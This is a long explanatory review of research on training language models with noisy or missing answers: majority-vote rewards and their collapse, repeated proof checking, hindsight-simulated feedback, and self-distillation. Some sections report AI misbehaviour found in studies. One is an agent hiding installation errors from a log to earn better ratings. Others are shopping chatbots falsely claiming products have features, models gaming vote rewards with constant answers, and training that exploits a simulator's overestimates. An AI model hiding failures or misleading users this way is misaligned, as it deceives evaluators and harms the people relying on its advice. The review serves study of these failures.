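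P(vote right) = Σ C(25, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4²⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 13 to 25.

If each independent attempt is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of 25 attempts is right 84.6% of the time, and a vote of 101 is right about 98% of the time. But if each attempt is right only 40% of the time, going from 25 attempts to 101 lowers the vote's accuracy from 15.4% to about 2%.

An average accuracy of 60% can therefore hide very different situations. Suppose a model averages 60% by being right 90% of the time on 60 questions and 15% of the time on 40 others. A vote of 25 attempts is right on almost all of the first group and almost none of the second, so voting doesn't raise the average. On the second group, about 85% of the attempts agree on the wrong answer, which looks like strong evidence that it is correct.

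Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these two sources of error. One is chance variation in which answers the model happens to produce. If the model's accuracy on a question with two answers is ρ, the probability that a vote of m attempts misses the model's true favorite is at most

exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²).

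At 60% accuracy, this guarantees a risk below 1% with 231 attempts. The other source of error is that the model's most common answer may be wrong, which no number of attempts can correct. Wang and colleagues note that a developer generally cannot detect this without outside information. Their training method gives less weight to answers from close votes. It matched or beat the best earlier method in 24 of 30 comparisons, but it addresses only chance variation.

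Voting across different models might help if they make different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) takes this approach with independently trained models. However, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. By the usual formula, n judges with correlation c carry as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones, so these ten are equivalent to about 3.5. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 4.8. The correlation was even higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

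### Why training on wrong votes can still help

Zuo and colleagues trained models on a test's questions, without the answers, and then gave them the same test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the 500 problems of MATH-500. On GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Its initial score was barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so its votes contained little information. Gains within MATH-500 were also smaller on harder questions. A model with 1.5 billion parameters gained 45 percentage points on the easiest of the five difficulty levels and 17 on the hardest.

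The AIME result is surprising because only 37% of the majority votes were right at the start of training. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the rewards were still right, because the model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them differed from the majority answer and correctly received zero. This explanation is incomplete. If five of 32 answers agree on a wrong result, one is right, and the other 26 are wrong in different ways, then 26 of the 32 rewards are correct, but training makes the shared wrong answer more likely and the right one less likely.

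*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers a better explanation. Each training step adds up the changes from a whole batch of questions and applies the total to parameters that all questions share. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own rewards accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. A wrong vote therefore does little harm by itself, and the damage depends on whether wrong votes on many questions push the model in the same direction. A hundred errors of equal size add up to a hundred times one error if they share a direction, but only about ten times if their directions are unrelated.

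To test this, Wilson and colleagues compared the change that various faulty rewards would make to a small model with the change that correct rewards would make. In the table, 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. (A correction for noise can push the estimate slightly above 1.)

| Reward | Share of rewards that are wrong | Agreement with the correct direction |
|---|---|---|
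| Correct rewards, flipped at random | 20% | 1.01 |
| Correct rewards, flipped for long right answers and short wrong ones | 20% | 0.29 |
| The same length rule, applied more widely | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |

At the same error rate, random errors canceled out, while errors that followed a common rule ruined the training signal. The majority vote's errors behaved like random ones. In the first batch for a larger model, the majority vote was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still made right answers more likely on an estimated 82% of them.

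Correct answers were still the better training signal over a full run. After 20 steps, the model's accuracy on single attempts at MATH-500 had risen by 24 percentage points when trained on votes and 26 when trained on correct answers. But the accuracy of its vote over 64 attempts rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% when trained on votes, and to 84.5% when trained on correct answers. Training on votes mostly brought single attempts closer to the accuracy the vote already had. Wilson and colleagues tested only mathematics, and they expect the method to fail where many questions involve the same misconception.

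### How training on votes collapses

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues ran essentially the same method for longer in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on three sets of math problems and tested it on competition problems not used in training. With each set, the model's accuracy peaked at about twice its level before training. For two of the sets, that peak matched the accuracy reached by training on correct answers.

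On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as it did in training on correct answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, or roughly 6,400 to 9,600 problems, at about 75% of the level that training on correct answers eventually reached. Then it collapsed, while the run with correct answers kept improving. The reward from votes jumped as accuracy collapsed, so a developer watching only the reward would have seen what looked like sudden success. The model's KL divergence from its original version also rose sharply. Its answers had turned into nearly random text followed by the same final result, almost regardless of the question.

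A model that gives the same answer to every question earns the highest possible reward, 1, every time. If 60% of a model's attempts at a question agree, its average reward is about 0.6, whether or not the majority is right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, training on this kind of reward drives the probability of the model's favorite answer toward 1, even if that answer is wrong.

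The collapse can be hard to detect with other tests. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model trained on votes also learned to end its answers with a consistent wrong result, but its reasoning stayed largely orderly. Its scores on programming and general knowledge were similar before and after the collapse.

Collapse is less likely with a small training set. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model soon settled on one answer to each problem. All attempts at a problem then received the same reward. Training compares each reward with the average for that problem, so it had nothing left to reinforce. They suggest that a large set keeps supplying new problems on which the attempts disagree, which pushes the model toward one habit that produces agreement on every problem. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also reports that collapse follows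 early gains and that small datasets prevent it.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They stopped training at the peak, which they could find with correct answers to 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174.
- They took all the votes from the original model before training began. A constant answer then earns almost nothing, because the model can no longer change the reference. Training was stable and reached about the same accuracy, though this reference still contains the original model's errors.
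- They used only the easiest third of the problems. Picking those on which the original model's attempts agreed most worked without any correct answers, and accuracy was still rising after three passes through the data.

Wilson and colleagues report a less favorable result for votes from the original model, which were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but much less effective at moving the model in the direction that correct answers would. Their runs lasted 20 steps, too short to show the benefit of preventing a collapse, so both findings may hold. The model may learn more per step from fresh votes, while fixed votes may be safer over hundreds of steps.

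According to *MS-TTRL* (2026), later methods have added confidence estimates and filters, but most still rely mainly on how often an answer appears. *Self-Evolve With a Reference* (2026) compares agreement among the current model's attempts with agreement among those of a fixed earlier copy. As the paper acknowledges, a higher score means only that the newer model's attempts agree with one another more.

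### Combining attempts instead of counting them

A vote uses only the final result of each attempt. *Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed copy of the original model to read eight attempts in full and write a new answer that reconciles them. This answer becomes the reference for the model being trained, which wrote the attempts. In mathematics, an attempt earns one point if its result matches the reference.

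Health advice has no single result to match, so the fixed copy turns the reference into at least five yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the answer recommends seeing a doctor. GPT-4o, a separate model, checks each attempt against them, and an attempt that meets four of five earns 0.8. Because the criteria come from the reference, an attempt loses no points for leaving out something the reference also left out.

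On MATH-500, single attempts by Qwen3 4B were right 79% of the time, a vote among eight attempts was right 81% of the time, and the combined answer was right 85% of the time. When the fixed copy saw only one attempt instead of eight, it was right 80% of the time, so most of the gain came from comparing attempts rather than from having one more try. On about 1% of questions, the combined answer was right even though all eight attempts were wrong, because it could combine correct steps from different attempts.

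Training on these references improved models by up to 33% on MATH-500 and up to 30% on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, relative to their original scores. The trained models usually outperformed the combined answers they had started from. Improvement leveled off once the eight attempts became so similar that there was little left to reconcile.

The training used no correct answers, but the health result depended on GPT-4o as well as the small models. GPT-4o, which was probably more capable, scored every attempt during training and also graded the final test, using criteria written by physicians. Any quirk in its scoring could therefore have raised both the training reward and the test score. The mathematics result is less open to this problem because a program compared the final answers with the correct ones.

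### Checking a proof many times

Majority voting cannot grade a mathematical proof, because two good proofs may have nothing in common. But one real error makes a proof faulty even if most checks miss it, so repeated checking can find problems that a vote would overlook. Suppose each check has a 20% chance of finding a particular flaw. A majority vote among 64 independent checks will almost certainly approve the flawed proof, but the chance that all 64 miss the flaw is 0.8⁶⁴, less than one in a million.

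False alarms add up in the same way. If each check has a 5% chance of reporting an error in a correct proof, 64 checks will produce at least one false alarm 96% of the time, so someone has to check the criticisms too.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with both kinds of check. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 if complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors, or 0 if fatally flawed. A verifier learned to write a criticism of a proof and predict its score, but it could earn the reward by giving a bad proof the right score while describing errors that did not exist. Mathematicians therefore also scored the criticisms, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to judge whether the errors were real. Adding its verdict to the reward raised the average quality of the criticisms from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed as accurate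 as before. The meta-verifier also measured this quality, so part of the rise may reflect the meta-verifier's biases rather than better criticisms.

Another model learned to write proofs and assess its own work, with the reward

0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × (quality of the self-assessment),

where s′ is the model's score for its own proof and s is the verifier's. If the proof is worthless, a model that admits this and correctly explains why receives 0.24, while one that claims full marks receives nothing.

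This rewards a model for admitting errors but not for stating how confident it is, because the formula uses plain distance. All else being equal, a model that is 70% sure of full marks does best by claiming them.

Repeated checks later replaced the mathematicians. The verifier wrote several reviews of each new proof, and whenever a review reported a problem, the meta-verifier checked that review several times. If enough of the reviews with the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If none of the reported problems held up, it received a 1. Unclear cases were discarded or sent to mathematicians. This procedure produced all the new labels in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgment.

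For the hardest problems, the final model started with 64 proofs, checked each 64 times, and used the criticisms to revise the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. Every problem it fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks. Expert scores had tied both the verifier and the meta-verifier to ground truth before automatic labels replaced those scores. Without the expert scores, all 64 checks could have missed the same kind of error, since repeating a check helps only if each check has some chance of finding the flaw.

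### When more computing time adds evidence

More computing time produces a better reference when it adds evidence or checks that the quick answer lacked, such as a solved subproblem, a contradiction between two attempts or a confirmed error in a proof. It does not help when the longer run only repeats the quick model's mistakes.

Developers can test for this with a small set of questions that have known answers. The most informative are those on which the quick model's most common answer is wrong, because collecting more votes doesn't correct them. In the experiment by Jayalath and colleagues, the combined answer differed from the vote on 4.8% of questions and was right on 86% of those, so it corrected the vote on about 4% of all questions. That is roughly a fifth of the questions the vote got wrong. On the other four-fifths, the model would still have been trained on a wrong answer.

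## Feedback given after the consequences are seen

People usually rate an AI's answer soon after reading it, before they see its consequences. An evaluator who waits to see them has evidence that nobody had when the model answered, and that more computing time could not have supplied.

### When the evaluator sees only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes reinforcement learning from human feedback when the evaluator sees only some of what an AI agent did. The evaluator forms a belief about the rest and rates the work by its expected value under that belief, so training favors whatever looks best to the evaluator.

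In the simplest example, an agent installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a package that requires the driver. The evaluator sees only a log. Installing the driver adds 1 point, a working CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also keep error messages out of the log, but hiding a failure this way subtracts a further r points because the evaluator dislikes concealment.

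If the log shows the failure, the evaluator values the work at 1 − 5 = −4. If the agent hides it, the log shows only the driver. The evaluator then assigns a probability h to a hidden failure and otherwise assumes that the agent never tried, so the work appears to be worth

1 − h(5 + r).

This is more than −4 whenever h < 5/(5 + r). With r = 5, hiding errors leads to a higher rating unless the evaluator puts the chance of concealment at 50% or more. An evaluator who puts it at 20% values the work at −1, while its true value is −9.

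Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Compared with the truly best behavior, the agent's behavior makes the evaluator overestimate its work by more on average, and it appears more valuable. The definition does not require an intention to deceive.

They call a second failure overjustification. The agent reduces how much the evaluator underestimates its work, but lowers the work's true value in the process. In their example, the agent can install the package NumPy either quietly or with a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. A quiet success leaves the same log as no attempt. Suppose the installation works 90% of the time, success earns 5 points, failure loses 1, and the long log takes 1 point off a success. The quiet installation has the highest true value, 4.4, compared with 3.5 for the one with the long log and 0 for not trying. Yet training never favors the quiet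 installation. If the evaluator thinks a quiet log has more than a 70% chance of meaning success, the agent scores highest by skipping the installation and getting credit for it anyway. Otherwise it scores highest by producing the long log.

Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always look the same to the evaluator, at least one of the two failures must occur whenever ratings favor behavior that is not truly best. A behavior's apparent value minus its true value equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. The best-looking behavior has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best behavior, so it must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

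The proof assumes an idealized evaluator who weighs every possible explanation of the log. Lang and colleagues tested its predictions only in simulations of these two examples, and the agent switched behavior almost exactly where the formulas predict. They also cite experiments by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues as evidence that language models learn deceptive behavior from evaluators with limited information or time.

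### Rating advice after the outcome

An evaluator who later tried to use CUDA would discover that it was missing. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025; Findings of ACL 2026) applies this idea to advice. The difficulty there is that the user must predict the future, and the AI's advice can distort that prediction.

They distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation. Its foresight value is the benefit the user expects, based on what they believe after the conversation. Its hindsight value is the benefit expected under a separate prediction of what will happen, made without using the conversation. The advice can change the hindsight value only by changing what the user decides to do, whereas it can change the foresight value just by making the user more optimistic.

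Collecting real outcomes is slow, and exposing people to the results of bad advice raises ethical problems, so Liang and colleagues simulate the outcomes. In the shopping version of their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, each comparison works as follows:

1. A simulated shopper who needs a particular feature asks two stores' chatbots about the products.
2. For each store, the shopper chooses one of three products or buys nothing.
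3. A simulator reports the outcome, such as whether the product has the feature.
4. The shopper says which store gave the better service.

Training then makes replies like the preferred one more likely.

Their theorem concerns how much of the future the evaluator has to see. It assumes that the benefit at each step lies within fixed limits, that each step counts for γ (gamma) times as much as the one before, and that the evaluator is more likely to prefer an outcome the more valuable it is. If the evaluator sees N steps, the difference in value between two outcomes is off by at most

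γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest benefit − lowest benefit) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and benefits between −1 and 1, the possible error is 18 for immediate feedback (N = 0). It falls to 2.2 after 20 steps and 0.09 after 50. The theorem does not cover mistakes in the simulator, for which Liang and colleagues rely on a separate argument.

### Why an inaccurate simulator can be enough

Suppose a laptop has a 30% chance of suiting a shopper. The shopper gains 1 by buying a laptop that suits them, loses 1 by buying one that doesn't, and gets 0 by buying nothing. Buying this laptop is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. If a chatbot convinces the shopper that the chance is 90%, the shopper expects a benefit of 0.8 and gives a high rating.

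Now suppose a simulator determines the outcome from the laptop's specifications, without using the conversation. It inaccurately gives the laptop a 45% chance of a good outcome. A purchase then scores −0.1 on average no matter how the chatbot described the laptop, so persuading the shopper to buy scores worse than advising against it.

But keeping the conversation out of the simulator doesn't protect against simulator errors that change which decision scores best. If the simulator gives the laptop a 60% chance, a purchase scores 0.2 on average. A chatbot with good evidence that the real chance is 30% then scores higher by talking the shopper into buying than by reporting that estimate.

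Liang and colleagues argue that the AI's own predictions can serve as the simulator. If the chatbot and the simulator both give the laptop a 60% chance, recommending it is honest but still bad advice. Using the AI's own predictions removes the conflict between its beliefs and the score, but no real outcome corrects those beliefs.

### Experiments with simulated and human shoppers

Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. They trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, with 10,000 comparisons per task. Llama-3.1-70B played both the user and the simulator. Every case had three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot saw the full descriptions, and the user had to ask about them.

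They measured utility, the real benefit to the user, separately from satisfaction. Utility was 0 if the user bought nothing and −1 if the purchase lacked the required feature. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. Satisfaction ratings also ran from −1 to 1.

The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B. DPO trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, while PPO uses a reward model. Under partial hindsight, the simulated shopper received limited information about the outcome.

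| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate, DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Immediate, PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, PPO, with the chatbot's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. In one conversation, a shopper needed a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot trained with immediate feedback recommended the cheapest set and said it had 8K, although the description didn't list a resolution. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the cheapest set that did have 8K. Restaurant and course advice showed the same pattern.

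Since the same 70-billion-parameter model gave both kinds of feedback, the improvement came from better information, not from a more capable evaluator. The gain was still modest in absolute terms, because a shopper who ignored the chatbot and bought nothing would have a utility of 0. The simulator's task was also easy, because the product description already determines whether a television has 8K resolution. The result of a medical treatment would have to be predicted.

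With partial hindsight, a chatbot can also still mislead users about the options they did not choose. In one failure, a shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot said that only a $950 model had them, although a $770 one did too. The shopper bought the $950 model, which did have adjustable racks, so the outcome did not expose the false claim. This purchase scores 0.81 on the utility measure. Full hindsight, which reveals all the relevant information, narrowed the gap between satisfaction and utility.

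Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with pre-written replies from two versions of Llama-3-8B. Each person received a requirement, made a choice, and rated the service on a five-point scale. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

| Result with human shoppers | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
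| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were nearly identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. The participants were shopping for an assigned feature rather than for themselves, so they may have been less careful than real buyers.

Training on the shopping task also affected truthfulness elsewhere. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether a model recognizes made-up answers, accuracy fell from 57% to 50% after training with immediate feedback and was 58% after training with hindsight. Across four kinds of hallucination test in TrustLLM, another collection, the average was 44% for the original model, 43% with immediate feedback and 50% with hindsight. So immediate feedback did some harm outside shopping, while hindsight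 improved on the original model by a very small to moderate amount.

### When training exploits the simulator

A shopper has four choices, so a simulator can work out the result of a decision without reading the sales pitch. It is harder to keep the model's claims from influencing the simulator when the model's output is the plan the simulator has to evaluate. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025), for example, uses projections of what would happen to society if people followed a model's advice. It reports better-aligned models, but if the advice is too optimistic, a projection that starts from it can be too optimistic as well.

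*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) shows how such errors can grow. A model proposed changes to other language models, and a simulator predicted how well the changes would work. When the simulator stayed fixed, the gap between its predicted rewards and the real ones rose sharply in the second half of training and reached about 2.0. When the researchers repeatedly updated the simulator with results from real experiments, the gap stayed below 1 and ended at 0.17. A simulator that was accurate at the start can become unreliable because training shifts the model toward proposals that the simulator overrates.

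Companies already have some real outcomes they could use as feedback. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) proposes learning from purchases, returns, repeated requests and cancellations. A return can reveal a problem that the customer couldn't see when rating the conversation, and the lack of a purchase can show that a polite customer gave up. The paper leaves open whether this works over long periods, and acknowledges that behavior is a biased signal too.

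### Good decisions with bad outcomes

Real outcomes depend partly on luck. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions. In one case, a physician decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with heart disease. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated the decision 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although they had the same information about the risks both times.

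*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. People rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after success and 0.45 after failure. The bias appeared even among people who said that outcomes should not count. Experts show it too. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors graded descriptions of diagnostic decisions out of 10, where 5 or below is a failing grade. They gave the same reasoning an average of 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly.

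Outcomes can still be legitimate evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that outcomes are most useful when the decision maker had information the evaluator lacks, especially if the decision maker has a reason to deceive. A language model with private information fits this description. In the CUDA example, software that won't run is evidence that the agent hid an error.

Luck also does less harm in training than in judging a single case, provided the reward is proportional to the benefit. The heart operation has a 92% chance of extending life by five years and an 8% chance of shortening it by ten, for an average gain of 3.8 years. If the reward equals the years gained, some good recommendations will receive bad scores, but over many patients training will favor the operation.

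Comparisons between outcomes don't have this property. Suppose a piece of advice brings a gain of 1 in 92% of cases and a loss of 20 in the rest, while the alternative always brings 0. The advice loses 0.68 on average, but an evaluator who always picks the better outcome will prefer it 92% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the usual way to model such choices, the probability of preferring an outcome that is better by d is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). The evaluator then prefers the harmful advice 67% of the time, because even a very large loss counts as only one lost comparison. Hindsight simulation also trains on comparisons, though chance played little part in its shopping tasks. Running each decision many times and showing the evaluator the average result would avoid the problem.

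Training on comparisons can also make the simulator less accurate. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026), further training on comparisons from a truthful judge caused a model that had predicted consequences accurately to move 33 to 43 percentage points of its probability to outcomes that never occur in the situation. Training on the outcomes themselves moved at most 1.4 points.

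Another approach changes what the comparisons are supposed to measure. Developers usually assume that people prefer whichever course of events had the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that the best action can, by chance, have a worse result than a poor one. It assumes instead that people compare regret, meaning how far each decision fell short of the best one available. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) explains that this allows for preferences over decisions as well as outcomes. To benefit from hindsight without outcome bias, an evaluator would have to use the outcome to learn what the model concealed, then ignore the outcome when judging the decision. The medical experiments suggest that people find the second step difficult.

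### Separating decisions from luck

In a simulation, developers can compare decisions under the same random events. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) has language models run simulated businesses, where a decision about stock may affect profits weeks later. The program restores a business to a chosen morning and runs four continuations with the same history and the same future random events. Suppose random events give each continuation's profit a standard deviation of $1,000. If the runs are independent, the difference between two profits has a standard deviation of about $1,414. If shared events give the two profits a correlation of 0.9, this falls to about $447, which makes a real difference between decisions easier to detect.

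When nobody can rerun events, a model can reassess its actions in light of the result. In *RELACE* (2026), the model that carried out a long task calculates how likely it was to take each action, first with the information it had at the time and then with the final result added. If these probabilities are exact, Bayes' rule gives

P(action | result) / P(action) = P(result | action) / P(result).

An action that did not change the probability of the result has a ratio of 1, so it deserves no credit or blame even if the task failed. Language models only estimate these probabilities, and their estimates may suffer from hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) instead trains a model to match a copy of itself that has seen the consequence.

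Bad luck can also affect language models' later decisions. In 256 artificial settings in *Lessons from Luck* (2026), models wrote lessons for future use after a choice between two tools of known reliability. When a sensible choice failed by chance, the lesson could lead a new session of the same model to choose the less reliable tool. Adding three sentences about decision quality to the lesson-writing instructions reduced the rate of choosing the less reliable tool after such failures to 7.5%.

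## Training on the words of a teacher that has seen the solution

The hindsight experiments used the extra information to compute a score. Developers can also give it to a teacher and train a student model to copy what the teacher writes. Suppose the teacher has seen how a coin landed and the student has not. The teacher writes "heads" or "tails" when asked, never "I don't know", so the student learns to write "heads" half the time and "tails" the other half.

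The student's probabilities for its next word are calibrated, because the teacher writes "heads" half the time. But each sentence the student writes states something about the coin without expressing any uncertainty, and half of these sentences are false.

### Copying words and matching beliefs

If the teacher reported a probability instead, the student would learn to be honest. The teacher would report 1 or 0, and the student's best report under the cross-entropy score would be the average, 0.5. Copying words also produces an average, but of a different kind. If training makes the teacher's texts more likely, or uses forward KL, the student's best probability for a text y in reply to a question x is

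p(y | x) = E[p_T(y | x, z) | x],

where z is what only the teacher has seen and p_T is the teacher's probability. The average of 0 and 1 is a number that the student can report. The average of the texts "heads" and "tails" is a student that picks one at random. A text that the teacher never writes, such as "I don't know" or "50%", has an average probability of zero.

Longer answers make this worse. In the teacher's texts, the word "heads" is reliable evidence that the coin landed heads, so the teacher can go on to describe who won the toss and what they chose. A student trained on these texts continues from its own guess as if it were an observation, so one random choice can lead to a detailed, consistent account of something that never happened.

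In 2021, Weihs and colleagues called this kind of failure the imitation gap. They proved that a student can end up behaving poorly if it imitates a teacher that acts on information the student lacks, according to *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of self-distillation by Robert and Qader (2026). The student guesses and doesn't learn to look for the missing information. Suppose a prize worth 1 is behind one of two doors, and the student can first look through a window to find it, for a penalty of 0.1. A teacher that has already seen the prize opens the right door without using the window. A student that copies it opens a door at random and earns 0.5 on average, whereas looking first would earn 0.9.

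Imitation can succeed when the student can recover the teacher's privileged information. Robert and Qader describe a driving experiment in which one agent learned to drive with the exact layout of the scene, and a second agent with only a camera learned to imitate it. The camera image contained the information the second agent needed. From cases like these, they conclude that privileged information helps a student that can reconstruct it when deployed, and harms one that has to act as if it had it.

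### Hallucination learned from better-informed writers

The same thing can happen when people write the answers for fine-tuning. Someone writing an answer about an obscure chemist looks up the chemist's year of birth and states it. Suppose the model can only narrow such dates down to 20 equally likely years. Many examples like this teach it to state a plausible year for any chemist, and for chemists outside the training examples it is right one time in 20. The other 19 times it hallucinates, meaning it states something false as fact, and it learned to do this from answers that were all true.

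A writer who knows less than the model causes the opposite error, by teaching the model to reply "I don't know" to questions it could answer. Avoiding both errors would require examples that express the model's uncertainty instead of the writer's.

### A copy of the student as the teacher

In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that sees something extra. Two groups published influential versions in January 2026. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, introduced On-Policy Self-Distillation, or OPSD, where "on-policy" means that the student trains on its own answers. Each step works as follows:

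1. The student reads a problem and writes an answer of up to 1,024 tokens.
2. The teacher, a fixed copy of the original model, reads the problem, a reference solution and the student's answer. It writes nothing. At each position in the answer, it computes a probability for each of about 150,000 possible next tokens.
3. A program measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's at each position and averages the results.
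4. Training changes the student to reduce this average.

In symbols, the quantity to reduce is

L = (1/N) Σ KL( p_T(· | x, s, y₍<ₙ₎) ‖ p_S(· | x, y₍<ₙ₎) ), summed over n from 1 to N,

where x is the problem, s the solution, y₍<ₙ₎ the student's answer before position n, and N the answer's length. In practice, the program also limits how much any single token can contribute. If the student gives "Wait" a probability of 20% at some point and the teacher gives it 2%, training makes "Wait" less likely there. The student receives this kind of correction at every token, whereas a right-or-wrong reward gives it one number for the whole answer.

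*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduced the second version, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). Its teacher can see feedback instead of a reference solution. In a programming task, for example, the teacher reads the error message from running the student's code before scoring that code.

Robert and Qader summarize the reported gains. OPSD raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 36.7% to a peak of 43.9% during training, and accuracy at the end was 41.1%. AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Overall, OPSD matched or beat GRPO, the usual form of reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards. It generated only one short answer per problem, while GRPO generated eight of up to 16,000 tokens each. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, SDPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 41.2%.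 Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO's advantage grows with model size, and that it can do worse than GRPO on weak models.

### How words of doubt disappear

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, noticed that SDPO shortened a model's answers in both chemistry and mathematics but improved accuracy only in chemistry. To find out why, they first examined what a model writes when it can see a solution. They chose 100 mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, had solved in one to four of eight attempts. They gave the model different amounts of help and counted its uses of ten words that often express doubt, including "wait", "maybe", "perhaps" and "check".

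| What the model saw besides the problem | Accuracy | Tokens per response | Words of doubt per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The final write-up of a solution, without the reasoning before it | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response the model had written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, including the reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

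Shorter responses account for only part of the drop, because the rate also fell, from about 14 words of doubt per 1,000 tokens without help to about 5 with the full solution. The write-up (second row) raised accuracy by 48 percentage points but removed only an eighth of the doubt, so the model mostly stopped expressing doubt when it had a line of reasoning to follow.

Kim and colleagues next fine-tuned two versions of the model, each on 800 correct responses that the model had written itself. It wrote one set without help and the other while it could see the full solution.

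| Examples used for fine-tuning | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.79% | 37.92% | 89.06% | 92.19% |
| 800 correct responses written without help | 51.04% | 40.00% | 87.66% | 90.93% |
| 800 correct responses written with the solution in view | 20.21% | 12.71% | 57.03% | 65.52% |

Training on the second set cut accuracy on AIME 2024 by more than half, even though every training example was correct. Like the teacher's choice of door, the helped responses go straight to the answer without showing how to search for it.

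SDPO had a similar effect. When the teacher had the full solution, SDPO lowered the same model's accuracy by about 40% on AIME 2024 and 15% on AMC 2023, an easier competition. Accuracy fell less when the teacher had only the write-up, but the model still scored lower than before training. GRPO slightly improved both scores.

One problem shows what the model lost. The task is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two numbers read across add up to 999 and the three read downward add up to 99. After training with GRPO, the model rechecked the problem's conditions several times and gave the correct answer, 45. After SDPO, it worked out that the two digits in each column must add up to 9, counted ten possibilities per column, and answered 1,000. It had ignored the requirement, which follows from the two sums, that the digits in the top row add up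 to 8.

The ten words could have missed other ways of expressing doubt, so Kim and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 count every expression of uncertainty. Responses averaged 21.4 before training, 24.4 after GRPO and 9.2 after SDPO. The model's next-token probabilities also became more concentrated after SDPO, so it had become more certain internally even though it was less accurate. Asking the teacher to express as much uncertainty as possible raised its words of doubt from 8.8 to only 31.4 per response, and training with this teacher still made the model perform substantially worse.

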